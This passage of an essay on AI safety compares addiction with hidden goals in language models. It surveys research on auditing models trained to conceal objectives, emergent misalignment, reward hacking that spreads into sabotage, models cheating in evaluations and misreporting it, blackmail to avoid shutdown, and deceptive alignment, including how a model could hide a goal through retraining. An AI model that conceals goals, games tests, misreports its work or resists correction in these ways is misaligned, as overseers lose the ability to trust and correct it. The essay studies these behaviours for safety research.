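One of the 52 biases gave the model a reason to hide its objective. According to the invented documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training. A model that planned ahead to protect its score should therefore have kept quiet as soon as it had the objective. But the public version confessed readily before the third stage, and in the conversation about odds it even mentioned the penalty for such admissions while making one. It began to hide its objective only after the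 researchers trained it to. Evidently, a fairly capable model with something to hide doesn't automatically hide it. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, though, and stronger models may hide an objective without being trained to.

### How auditors look for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to work out what was wrong with their model. The three teams that succeeded could search the training data and inspect the model's internal activity, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

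Researchers can inspect a model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks its internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable. In the public version, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature responded to the invented documents about biases. This suggests that a single mechanism produced habits that looked unrelated.

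Auditors can also ask questions in ways that the concealment training did not cover, such as having the model write the user's next message or complete a text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. On the original model, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts and the second in 11.4%. Both almost always failed on the public version.

AI systems can do some of this work. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator solved the original puzzle 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the investigator, so the investigator may do worse on others.

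*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) was a larger test, with 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Another is faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

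The best tool had a second model write many varied openings of texts for the target to complete. Tools for inspecting internal activity helped less, and they made the investigator slightly worse in the hardest cases. The hardest cases were models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had then received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. Across all the tools, the investigator caught these models only 22% of the time. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. A current investigator would probably do better, although the models to be audited have improved too.

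Audits can also find hidden goals that aren't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from models whose prompt forbade them to deny having a goal. The auditor rarely cleared a model that had no hidden goal, usually because it picked out something vague and harmless that would fit most models. Similarly, when Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

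Auditors do much better when a model is not hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A human auditor with an AI assistant examined these three and two other models, caught all three saboteurs and cleared the other two.

### Whether narrow training stays narrow

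The hidden objectives in these audits stayed fairly narrow by design. When the researchers taught a behaviour by example in *AuditBench*, they mixed 3,000 demonstrations with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

Without such precautions, training a model on a narrow behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, about 20% of the answers were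 harmful. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, training on the same flawed code did not make the model give harmful answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. That model gave harmful answers on other subjects when the phrase was present and seemed normal when it was absent. Tests that don't include the trigger phrase can therefore miss harmful behaviour that extends to many subjects.

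The basic finding has held up under better controls. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed. The researchers scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. Models with nearly the same overall score often misbehaved in very different ways, so an honesty test could miss a model whose training had mainly made it abusive.

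The spread is uneven, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how similar each of 822 prompts was to the training data. The more a prompt differed from that data, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also roughly halved the effect.

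Some researchers think that narrow training brings out an "evil persona" that the model learned from human writing. Li and colleagues argue against this, because models they simply instructed to play an evil character did not become less harmful as prompts moved further from the training data. If they are right, emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from examples, and developers may be able to predict which subjects it will affect.

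Some reported results also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover from harmful training after only a few good examples, but the recovery depended mostly on the length of the responses. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly move models into and out of misalignment.

A model trained only on bad financial advice can also misbehave on other subjects. One explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models that gave bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changes in behavior on other subjects. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's group found the general solution more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues then varied how the learning rate rose and fell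 during training on risky financial advice, to see whether a narrower solution was easy to find. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well and misbehaved less on other subjects.

These results are evidence against the idea that a bad behaviour will naturally stay limited to one area. But a developer's full training covers thousands of subjects, most of them taught well, which might keep a bad behaviour from spreading, much as the ordinary conversations did in *AuditBench*.

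### What models learn from reward hacking

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad behaviour than insecure code written by researchers, because models discover it during normal training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own development where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

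Anthropic then gave the model ordinary chatbot training. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, using tools to do work. Questioning it in a chat would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also found a simple remedy, which was to say in the training instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model then cheated just as much but misbehaved far less elsewhere. As with the insecure code, how far the misbehaviour spread depended on whether the original behaviour counted as wrong in its context.

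Others have reproduced only part of this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used models whose parameters are public. These models could cheat by, for example, making a program quit with a success signal before the tests could run. Most of them learned to cheat reliably, but the effect on other behaviour varied greatly between evaluations. The table gives the share of misaligned responses for four training runs in which the models had learned about the tricks from documents.

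| Training run | General questions | Questions about AI alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

A tester who asked only general questions would have thought these models nearly harmless. The figures for Olmo 7B need some caution, because a control version that could not cheat also became slightly more misaligned. In another setting, the largest model the team trained became less misaligned.

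Golechha and colleagues also saw what looks like concealment, though they had not trained for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In some runs, the researchers penalised the model for drifting too far from how it originally wrote. Those models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty probably favoured reasoning that looked normal, so the model could have learned to give a misleading account without planning to mislead, though the account would still deceive a supervisor who relied on it.

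Models can differ in whether learning some ways to cheat leads them to use others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on one set of ways to cheat on coding problems and tested them on another. Qwen models used the methods they hadn't been trained on more often only when explicitly asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

### Good behaviour that stays narrow

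Training a model to behave well can also have narrower effects than developers intend. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to stop this in older versions of Claude. Training directly on similar scenarios improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those dilemmas were quite different from the test scenarios. Training on documents that explained the principles Claude should follow, and the reasons for them, also helped.

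Training on those stories had a narrow effect and training on insecure code had a wide one, but the two results are compatible. Bad behaviour tends to spread when a general change is the easiest way to fit the training examples, and good behaviour may fail to spread when a local rule, such as "don't blackmail people in stories like this one", is enough to fit them. A model could then be honest on the subjects its developers trained and tested, and dishonest on others. This would resemble Daniel's honesty at work, but the cause would be a gap in training rather than a hidden goal.

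### Whether models admit to cheating

Developers can study cheating without building a model that cheats, because leading models already do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on computer-hacking skill cheated, though nobody had prompted them to. It counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some cheating.

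The models often recognised the rules that they broke. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions for itself. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. These answers were not necessarily lies, since a model that accurately describes its action and calls it a reasonable exception may be making excuses but has hidden nothing.

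Models also give misleading answers when they have no obvious narrow goal to protect. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, gave seven leading models software requests that could not be met, such as proving from a few tests that a system had no defects. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if the model recognised the problem and still presented the request as achievable. About half of the answers were deceptive, even without added pressure or reward. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the rate in everyday use is presumably much lower. But if a model with a hidden goal misleads people about ordinary work, researchers can't attribute this to the goal without checking how often the same model misleads people when it doesn't have that goal.

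### Honesty when admission costs nothing

If models mislead people because training rewards a good impression, removing that reward should make them more honest. OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Manas Joglekar and colleagues. After giving its main answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. A judge scored the report only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore cheat and admit it without losing any of that reward. People also report drug use more accurately when an admission has no consequences.

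In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

A model that fails to confess is not always lying, since it may have misunderstood an instruction and be unable to tell that it broke it. A model under strong pressure to confess may also invent faults, as some of the audited models did. The method also relies on a judge that can usually tell an honest confession from a dishonest one. If the judge were easy to fool, training could reward confessions that only sounded honest, and they would have the same weakness as the original answers.

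Confession training nevertheless shows that a model can keep cheating for a reward and still report it truthfully, provided that training rewards the two separately. This fits the earlier calculation about Ruth and Daniel, in which hiding a bet is wasted effort if nobody would be angry or interfere. A developer, however, would want to interfere, and would probably use confessions to find and remove the cheating. OpenAI's arrangement removes the penalty for confessing within training, but a model that could predict its own retraining might still have a reason to hide its cheating.

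### Language models at the slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for something like addiction in six language models by giving each one $100 to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of each bet, and the best financial choice was to stop at once.

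When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model. In a follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, being able to change the bet mattered more than the size of the maximum bet. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5% when it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again after every round, up to $70. Like many human gamblers, it tended to bet a larger share of its money after a loss.

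In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised the target as they played, so it rarely led them to stop.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe patterns of choice and don't claim that the models felt craving. They had not trained the models to gamble, and the models may have been repeating patterns from human writing about gambling. The experiment also had no equivalent of Ruth, because nobody in the game would object to a bet or take the money away, so the models had nothing to gain by hiding their bets. The study shows that reckless betting can occur without concealment, but it doesn't show whether these models would have hidden their betting from someone who wanted them to stop.

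### What deceptive output can show

Deceptive output alone does not show that a model has a deceptive goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number in several runs and gets different answers. This looks like lying, but the model had no particular number to lie about, because its state depends only on the text so far, which is the same in every run. When Shkolnikov instead wrote a secret number into the instructions, two models recalled it almost perfectly.

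A model can also produce a false statement by chance. The program that runs the model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by the probability the model gives it. Shkolnikov found cases in which a model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one, but the program picked the false one.

His strongest objection is that the goal in many experiments may not be the model's own. The prompt gives the model a role, an objective and an obvious reason to deceive, so the model may be continuing a story, much as a person might read out a misleading script that someone else wrote. In one of his tests, he gave models the role of a trader who had used inside information and would lose the gains by reporting the source. Adding an instruction to hide the source raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in another, compared with giving only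 the objective and the circumstances.

Another of his tests supports the claim that models use general skills to conceal. He varied whether the trader's manager already knew about the inside information. The two models favoured concealment more when she did not know, by 33 and 13 points, even though it earned the trader nothing extra. The models were evidently responding to what the manager could still learn. But the effect was much smaller when he worded the question negatively. A role that stressed profit also increased concealment even when concealment would lose money, a mistake that a careful planner would have avoided.

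The objection has less force against the experiments on hidden objectives. Marks and colleagues trained the goal into their model and never claimed that the model had invented it. Shkolnikov also accepts that a misled customer or supervisor is harmed wherever the goal came from. The source matters more for predicting what the model will do. Removing a prompt should remove a goal that came from it, but a goal trained into the parameters will still be there in the next conversation.

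*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, more broadly. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, and rarely counted how often apes produced nonsense. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a famous story about GPT-4, which is said to have hired a worker online to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and to have pretended to be blind to persuade the worker. A researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser, and the full transcript is not public.

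Critics also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. A model given conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down will sometimes ignore one of them, but it might also be inconsistent when given conflicting instructions about a harmless choice, such as which of two desserts to pick. Claims about ordinary training can also fail closer checks. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examines a study which concluded that training on human ratings teaches models to mislead people, and reports a failed attempt to reproduce the study's results in the one setting tested.

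Some newer experiments answer these criticisms better than others. Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls, Golechha and colleagues included models that could not cheat, and *AuditBench* counts successes over hundreds of runs. Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail test is still a contrived story, and a model's score on it is a poor guide to how often it would blackmail anyone in real work. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not conclude that it is impossible or unlikely. They note that models are trained on human writing, which describes every kind of deception people practise.

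## How a compulsion differs from a goal reinforced by training

A gambler who hides his bets and a model that hides an objective can leave similar evidence, even if the processes inside them are very different. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that people with addictions are a useful real-world example of a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. As a doctor on a psychiatric ward, Mir-Montazeri has treated many patients with addictions.

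### The case for the analogy

Their main example is "Dave", a composite of several patients. He starts taking drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and becomes homeless after fights with his family about it. Every so often he comes home in tears and asks to sleep on the couch. His family takes him in, believing he has changed, and a few days later he disappears with their money and anything else he can carry.

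Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare people like Dave to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, because these help with almost any goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of them in people with addictions: acquiring resources, improving technology and keeping the final goal unchanged. They admit that the last is a stretch. Few people set out to stay addicted, but many drug users spend their time with other users, which makes it harder to stop.

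People with addictions do not generally try to become more intelligent or to protect their own lives. The lack of self-preservation is a serious difference, because a true maximiser would guard its life carefully so that it could keep taking the drug. People who inject heroin often risk their lives for a single dose. The essay also claims that people resemble rational maximisers more closely as their addiction progresses and they lose interest in food, sex and old friends. But the patients who gave up cocaine for modest vouchers were not maximising their cocaine use.

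The essay's explanation of lying is more convincing. Dave needs a bed and money, and his family will provide them only if they think he wants to stop. He works out what would persuade them and acts as if he shares their aim until he has what he needs. Daniel only needs Ruth to leave him alone. An AI model with a hidden goal might need its developers both to help it, by releasing it, and to leave it alone, by not retraining it.

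Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner concede in a footnote to their essay that people with addictions seem to lie only when they can gain something by it. That would support the claim that they remain honest in other situations, but a ward doctor mostly meets patients who want something, such as a prescription, and seldom sees how they behave when they don't. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also concede that addiction tends to erode mental ability, which limits the harm a person can do, and that an AI has no such limit by default.

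They also doubt that addiction is a good model of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well during training to keep its real goal from being changed, and expects to pursue that goal once the threat of change has passed. Dave faces no such immediate threat. His family may push him into treatment, but treatment rarely works on people who don't want it, whereas developers can change a model's parameters without its consent. A model that understood this would have a stronger reason to pretend than Dave does.

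### What makes an action compulsive

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) imagined three people with the same addiction, each with a craving that always wins. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The "wanton" addict has no preference about which of his desires should win.

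All three might be equally good at hiding their drug use, since Frankfurt allows that even a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. But only the willing addict protects his craving because he wants to have it, which makes him a better example of Bostrom's goal-protecting agent than drug users who keep each other company. It is unclear whether a language model can have such attitudes towards its own goals. This may not matter much, because a model without them would also have a reason to avoid retraining if it could foresee it. A model whose current goal is high test scores could predict that a retrained version would pursue them less.

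Frankfurt assumed that the craving was irresistible, and many philosophers have since rejected that idea. Henden (2013), in *Addictive actions*, discusses a view he attributes to R. Jay Wallace, that cravings capture attention. On this view, a craving keeps presenting the drug as something to enjoy, whatever the person has decided, and so tempts them into taking it. Henden objects that a desire that is hard to avoid having need not be hard to resist. For example, many people have violent or sexual thoughts that they never act on.

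One view is that addiction is compulsive as a pattern of behaviour. A person could refuse any particular dose but would find it extremely hard to give up the habit, even with a sincere effort. This separates addiction from ordinary weakness of will, since many people with addictions try hard to stop themselves and fail. In an example of ordinary weakness of will, the philosopher J. L. Austin described calmly taking two portions of ice cream at a formal dinner, without trying to stop himself, although he thought he should abstain.

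Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe a craving as something between a desire and an intention. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg may stop wanting to after deciding that Moscow would be better, but a craving survives the knowledge that the drug is harmful, and leads to action unless self-control stops it. In one experiment they cite, rats that had earlier received amphetamine pressed a lever twice as often as other rats when they heard a sound linked to a reward, even after ten days without the drug. Self-control takes effort, and stress and tiredness weaken it. People also use it less if they expect it to fail, so telling someone that they can't control an addiction may make them less able to control it.

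The psychologist Gene Heyman puts more weight on choice. As Holton and Berridge report, he concluded from national surveys that most people with addictions stop by their mid-thirties, and that most of those who continue have other psychiatric illnesses. He argues that people keep using drugs because they compare only today's options and overlook how today's dose will affect their future. Holton and Berridge reply that people who have been through withdrawal know the consequences better than anyone, yet they are much more likely to take up the drug again than other people are to start.

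Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, also denies that cravings are irresistible. She argues that researchers could show a craving was irresistible only by finding that drug use persists no matter what and that desire explains why. In early experiments, 90% of rats given unlimited cocaine died within three weeks. Their drug use appears to have persisted no matter what, but habit could explain this as well as desire could. She also thinks people crave drugs for different reasons. A cue may set off the craving, the person may want something the drug provides, or they may have become attached to the drug itself.

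### The urge and the lie

These accounts are about taking the drug, which is a different act from lying about it. Suppose Daniel cannot stop himself from betting when a match comes on. He may still have told Ruth the story about the bonus when no match was on and he felt no craving, and he had to choose a story that fitted what she knew about their savings. In Holton and Berridge's terms, the craving pushes him directly towards the bet, while the lie is an ordinary means to an end, and he would probably drop it if it stopped working.

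The line is less clear when someone lies in the middle of an urge. A man who needs £50 within the hour may invent a reason to borrow it almost as automatically as he places the bet. Self-deception also blurs the line. In her earlier work on denial, Pickard concludes that addiction is as much a disorder of thinking as of motivation, so some people may believe their own false denials. But the tribunal that heard Sedgley's case accepted that he was addicted and still found him dishonest.

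The distinction is useful for thinking about language models whether or not they have urges. A developer who can't yet find or remove a bad goal may still be able to reward the model for reporting its actions, as OpenAI did with confessions.

### Where the motive comes from

Drugs interfere with learning itself, as in Redish's model. Holton and Berridge add that the resulting desire can attach to whatever else was present when the person took the drug. For example, some cocaine users search for white specks that are only sugar or pebbles. Gambling involves no drug that interferes with learning, so a gambling compulsion must have begun with something the person enjoyed or found rewarding in another way. Ainslie (2024) argues that reward works the same way in addictions as in healthy choices, and that only the time course differs.

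A model that learns to alter tests is more like a gambler than a drug user. The training program works as designed, and the fault is in what the score measures. If the model changed its own score directly, that would be the closest equivalent to taking a drug.

Alex Turner (a different Turner from the gambling researcher), who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that trained systems would mostly not want to seize control of their own reward. He imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even after the robot works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize it, because training has made it care about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to care about pressing the button instead and leave the rubbish where it is.

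Turner uses drugs to make the same point. If learning from reward always produced a creature that pursued reward, people would cross the world to take cocaine. Most people don't, which he thinks is partly because they can foresee that they would stop caring about things they now value. Reward therefore shapes what a learner wants, but the learner doesn't necessarily come to want reward. If he is right, it is misleading to call a reward-hacking model addicted to reward.

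Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later reassessment, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise unless someone encourages it. He would be wrong if, for example, a model that had gone through ordinary training tried to influence its own reward and usually preferred a higher reward to finishing the task.

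Turner also points out that most reward hacking requires no interest in the score itself. When Anthropic gradually led an older Claude model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, by his count. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered, but weaker evidence about its motives, since a model could pursue reward without tampering. His argument covers only one family of training methods. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern thinks reward becomes the target for a broad range of methods.

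If Turner is broadly right, auditors who look only for a goal of scoring highly may miss the goal that training produced. It could be anything that usually accompanied a high score, such as passing tests, pleasing a reviewer or sounding confident. A family worried about heroin, by contrast, knows what to look for. Auditors could tell these possible goals apart with, for example, a task in which a correct program fails a faulty test. Once developers know the goal, correcting the scoring will prevent further bad lessons, but it won't remove what the model has already learned.

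### Conflict with other values

Many people with addictions want to stop, and this can lead them to reveal the problem. A gambler who wants to quit may confess or ask a casino to ban him, while one who is content to keep gambling has less reason to do either.

Models sometimes seem conflicted too. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against superhuman AI, notes that ChatGPT could describe encouraging a user's delusions as harmful and still encourage them in a long conversation. The page also repeats one user's complaint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and cheated again in places that were harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in the British tests.

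If Anyone Builds It offers two explanations for why a model might condemn cheating and still cheat. The model may fail to use, in a long conversation, knowledge it shows when someone asks it directly, or it may be pursuing other goals. Separate parts of training may also have produced the words and the actions. If human raters rewarded the model for condemning cheating and automatic tests rewarded it for cheating, it could do both without any inner struggle.

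Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. When Daniel says that gambling is hurting his family, he probably expresses a value that has some influence on what he does, even if his desire to bet is usually stronger. A model's condemnation of cheating might have no influence on what it does. The story about harder-to-spot cheating is also weaker evidence of cunning than it seems, because people usually find the obvious cheating first, and whatever they find later will tend to be harder to spot.

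Researchers could test these explanations by showing a model its own statement condemning cheating just before it has a chance to cheat. If it stops cheating, it had probably failed to apply that view to what it was doing, and reminders or training in more varied situations should help. If it keeps cheating, its stated view has little influence on its behavior. If it also starts to hide the cheating, it may have a goal to protect.

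Therapists do something similar in motivational interviewing. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe a version in which patients choose cards naming the values that matter most to them, such as love or honesty, and explain how they live by them. Sooner or later, this reveals a conflict between those values and their drug use. The method relies on values that already influence the patient, and developers can't assume that a model has such values.

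### Timing and incentives

A person's beliefs, like their cravings and preferences, can change between Monday and Saturday. *Addiction*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction*, argues that changes of belief can explain many lapses without self-deception. If Daniel's beliefs change in this way, Ruth will learn more by checking the account on Saturday than by asking him on Monday.

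A model's parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so no craving builds up in between. The text it receives does change, so auditors need to vary the situation instead of waiting. They can also repeat the same situation thousands of times, which Ruth can't do with Daniel.

People can also use calm periods to limit what they can do later. In *Diachronic and Externally-Scaffolded Self-Control in Addiction*, Burdman (2022) gives the example of Paula, who leaves her cash and cards at home before going to a nightclub and asks a friend to keep an eye on her. A model has no calm periods, but it may condemn cheating in one setting and cheat in another. Developers could ask it to design checks on its later work in the setting where it condemns cheating, although a model with a goal to protect might leave gaps in them.

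Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, measures control by how far a person would respond to good reasons to act differently. Many people with addictions have a fair amount of control in this sense. Holton and Berridge point out that smokers wait until the end of a flight to smoke, and that pilots and anaesthetists are remarkably good at quitting when they would lose their jobs over a positive test.

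Incentives can also have lasting effects. Henden cites a study of patients who had received vouchers, in which the share who were off drugs rose from 60% to almost 80% over the year after the vouchers ended. Once they had quit, the patients may have found other reasons to stay off drugs.

An incentive for a model can be a consequence mentioned in the prompt, such as a later check of the work, which may affect how the model behaves. It can also be a reward or penalty in training, which changes the model itself. If cheating falls sharply when the prompt mentions a check, it isn't a fixed habit, and auditors should expect more of it when nothing indicates that the work will be checked. Penalties in training can backfire, because penalising only detected cheating will favour cheating that goes undetected.

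### Ability and recovery

A family may first notice an addiction because the person's health or work gets worse. Developers can't rely on a similar warning, because training that strengthens a bad goal can also improve a model's skills, and reward hacking raises its scores, so the problem can look like progress. A model also has no equivalent of lost sleep or an empty bank account to slow it down, so developers have to set limits from outside, for example by restricting the tools and accounts it can use.

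Many addictions end with little treatment. Holton and Berridge suggest several reasons. Self-control keeps developing into the mid-twenties, partners and careers give people more reason to stop as they approach thirty, and cravings may weaken as dopamine levels fall with age. But the underlying desire can last a long time, and a familiar place can bring it back.

A model won't grow out of a goal in this way. Ending the reward won't remove the goal either, whereas most patients with compulsions caused by dopamine agonists improve when they stop taking the drug. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest AI equivalents of several treatments. Their equivalent of naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, is editing a model's motives. Their equivalent of methadone is offering the model a less harmful goal, and their equivalent of group therapy is having several AIs watch one another for signs of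 misalignment.

They add that editing would require either the AI's cooperation or tight restrictions on what it can do. In practice, developers who hold the parameters can retrain a model without its cooperation. But they can't easily confirm that the goal is gone, because a model acting to preserve it could behave well until the retraining was over. Auditors should therefore retest the model in the situations where the bad behaviour first appeared, since the right input might bring it back, as a cue brings back a craving.

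Unlike doctors, developers can also return to a copy of the model saved before it had the goal and train it differently. They lose any useful training that came later, and this works only if they can tell when the goal first appeared.

### An adversary on one matter

The analogy's most worrying implication is that an agent could cooperate on almost everything and still act as an adversary on one matter. The argument has five premises, and the first four come from the calculation about Daniel and Ruth:

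1. The agent strongly wants one kind of outcome.
2. The people around it would interfere if they knew.
3. It can predict and influence what they believe.
4. It expects hiding to work often enough to be worth the effort.
5. It has no reason to deceive them about anything else.

An agent like this has a reason to deceive people about one matter and be honest about the rest, and it doesn't need to be hostile to them. Daniel may love Ruth and still treat her as an opponent when a bank statement arrives.

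An agent with a reason to deceive won't necessarily do so. Some people want something badly, could easily get away with a lie and still tell the truth because they value honesty. Training might give a model a similar commitment, but it would have to hold even where honesty threatened the model's goal, and good behaviour on ordinary subjects would not show that it holds there.

The assumption that the agent has no other reason to deceive is also doubtful, because one secret can require several cover stories, as Daniel's does. A model that altered some tests might also have to misdescribe its method and exaggerate its confidence in the result. Auditors can look for dishonesty about these related subjects even if they don't know the model's goal.

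Honesty tests on subjects unrelated to a hidden goal are much less useful against an agent that lies only to protect that goal than against one that lies about many things. Suppose a developer gives an honesty test on ordinary subjects to 1,000 models. Of these, 900 have no hidden goal, 50 have one and lie about many things, and 50 have one and lie only to protect it. The test is passed by 80% of the models with no hidden goal, 80% of those that lie only to protect a goal, and 20% of those that lie about many things.

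Of the 770 models that pass, only ten (1.3%) lie widely, compared with 5% before the test. Another 40 (5.2%) have a hidden goal and lie only to protect it, slightly more than the original 5%. The developer therefore has good reason to worry less about general dishonesty, but not about a model that lies only to protect its goal.

The human cases support the first four premises as a description of what can happen. Stevens and Taylor both had a strong motive, faced people who would have stopped them, and were skilled enough to keep their secrets for years. Their cases count against the idea that a capable agent must be either trustworthy or hostile in everything it does. They offer much weaker support for the fifth premise, because nobody has properly measured the honesty of people with addictions in unrelated matters.

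Some of the premises are plausible for AI. Developers would probably retrain a model if they found it had a harmful goal, and models can already take some account of what a listener knows. But the human cases can't show whether ordinary training gives models lasting goals of this kind, whether models would expect to benefit from hiding them, or whether they would be dishonest about only one matter. Finding out will require experiments on models that acquired a goal in ordinary training and were not taught to hide it.
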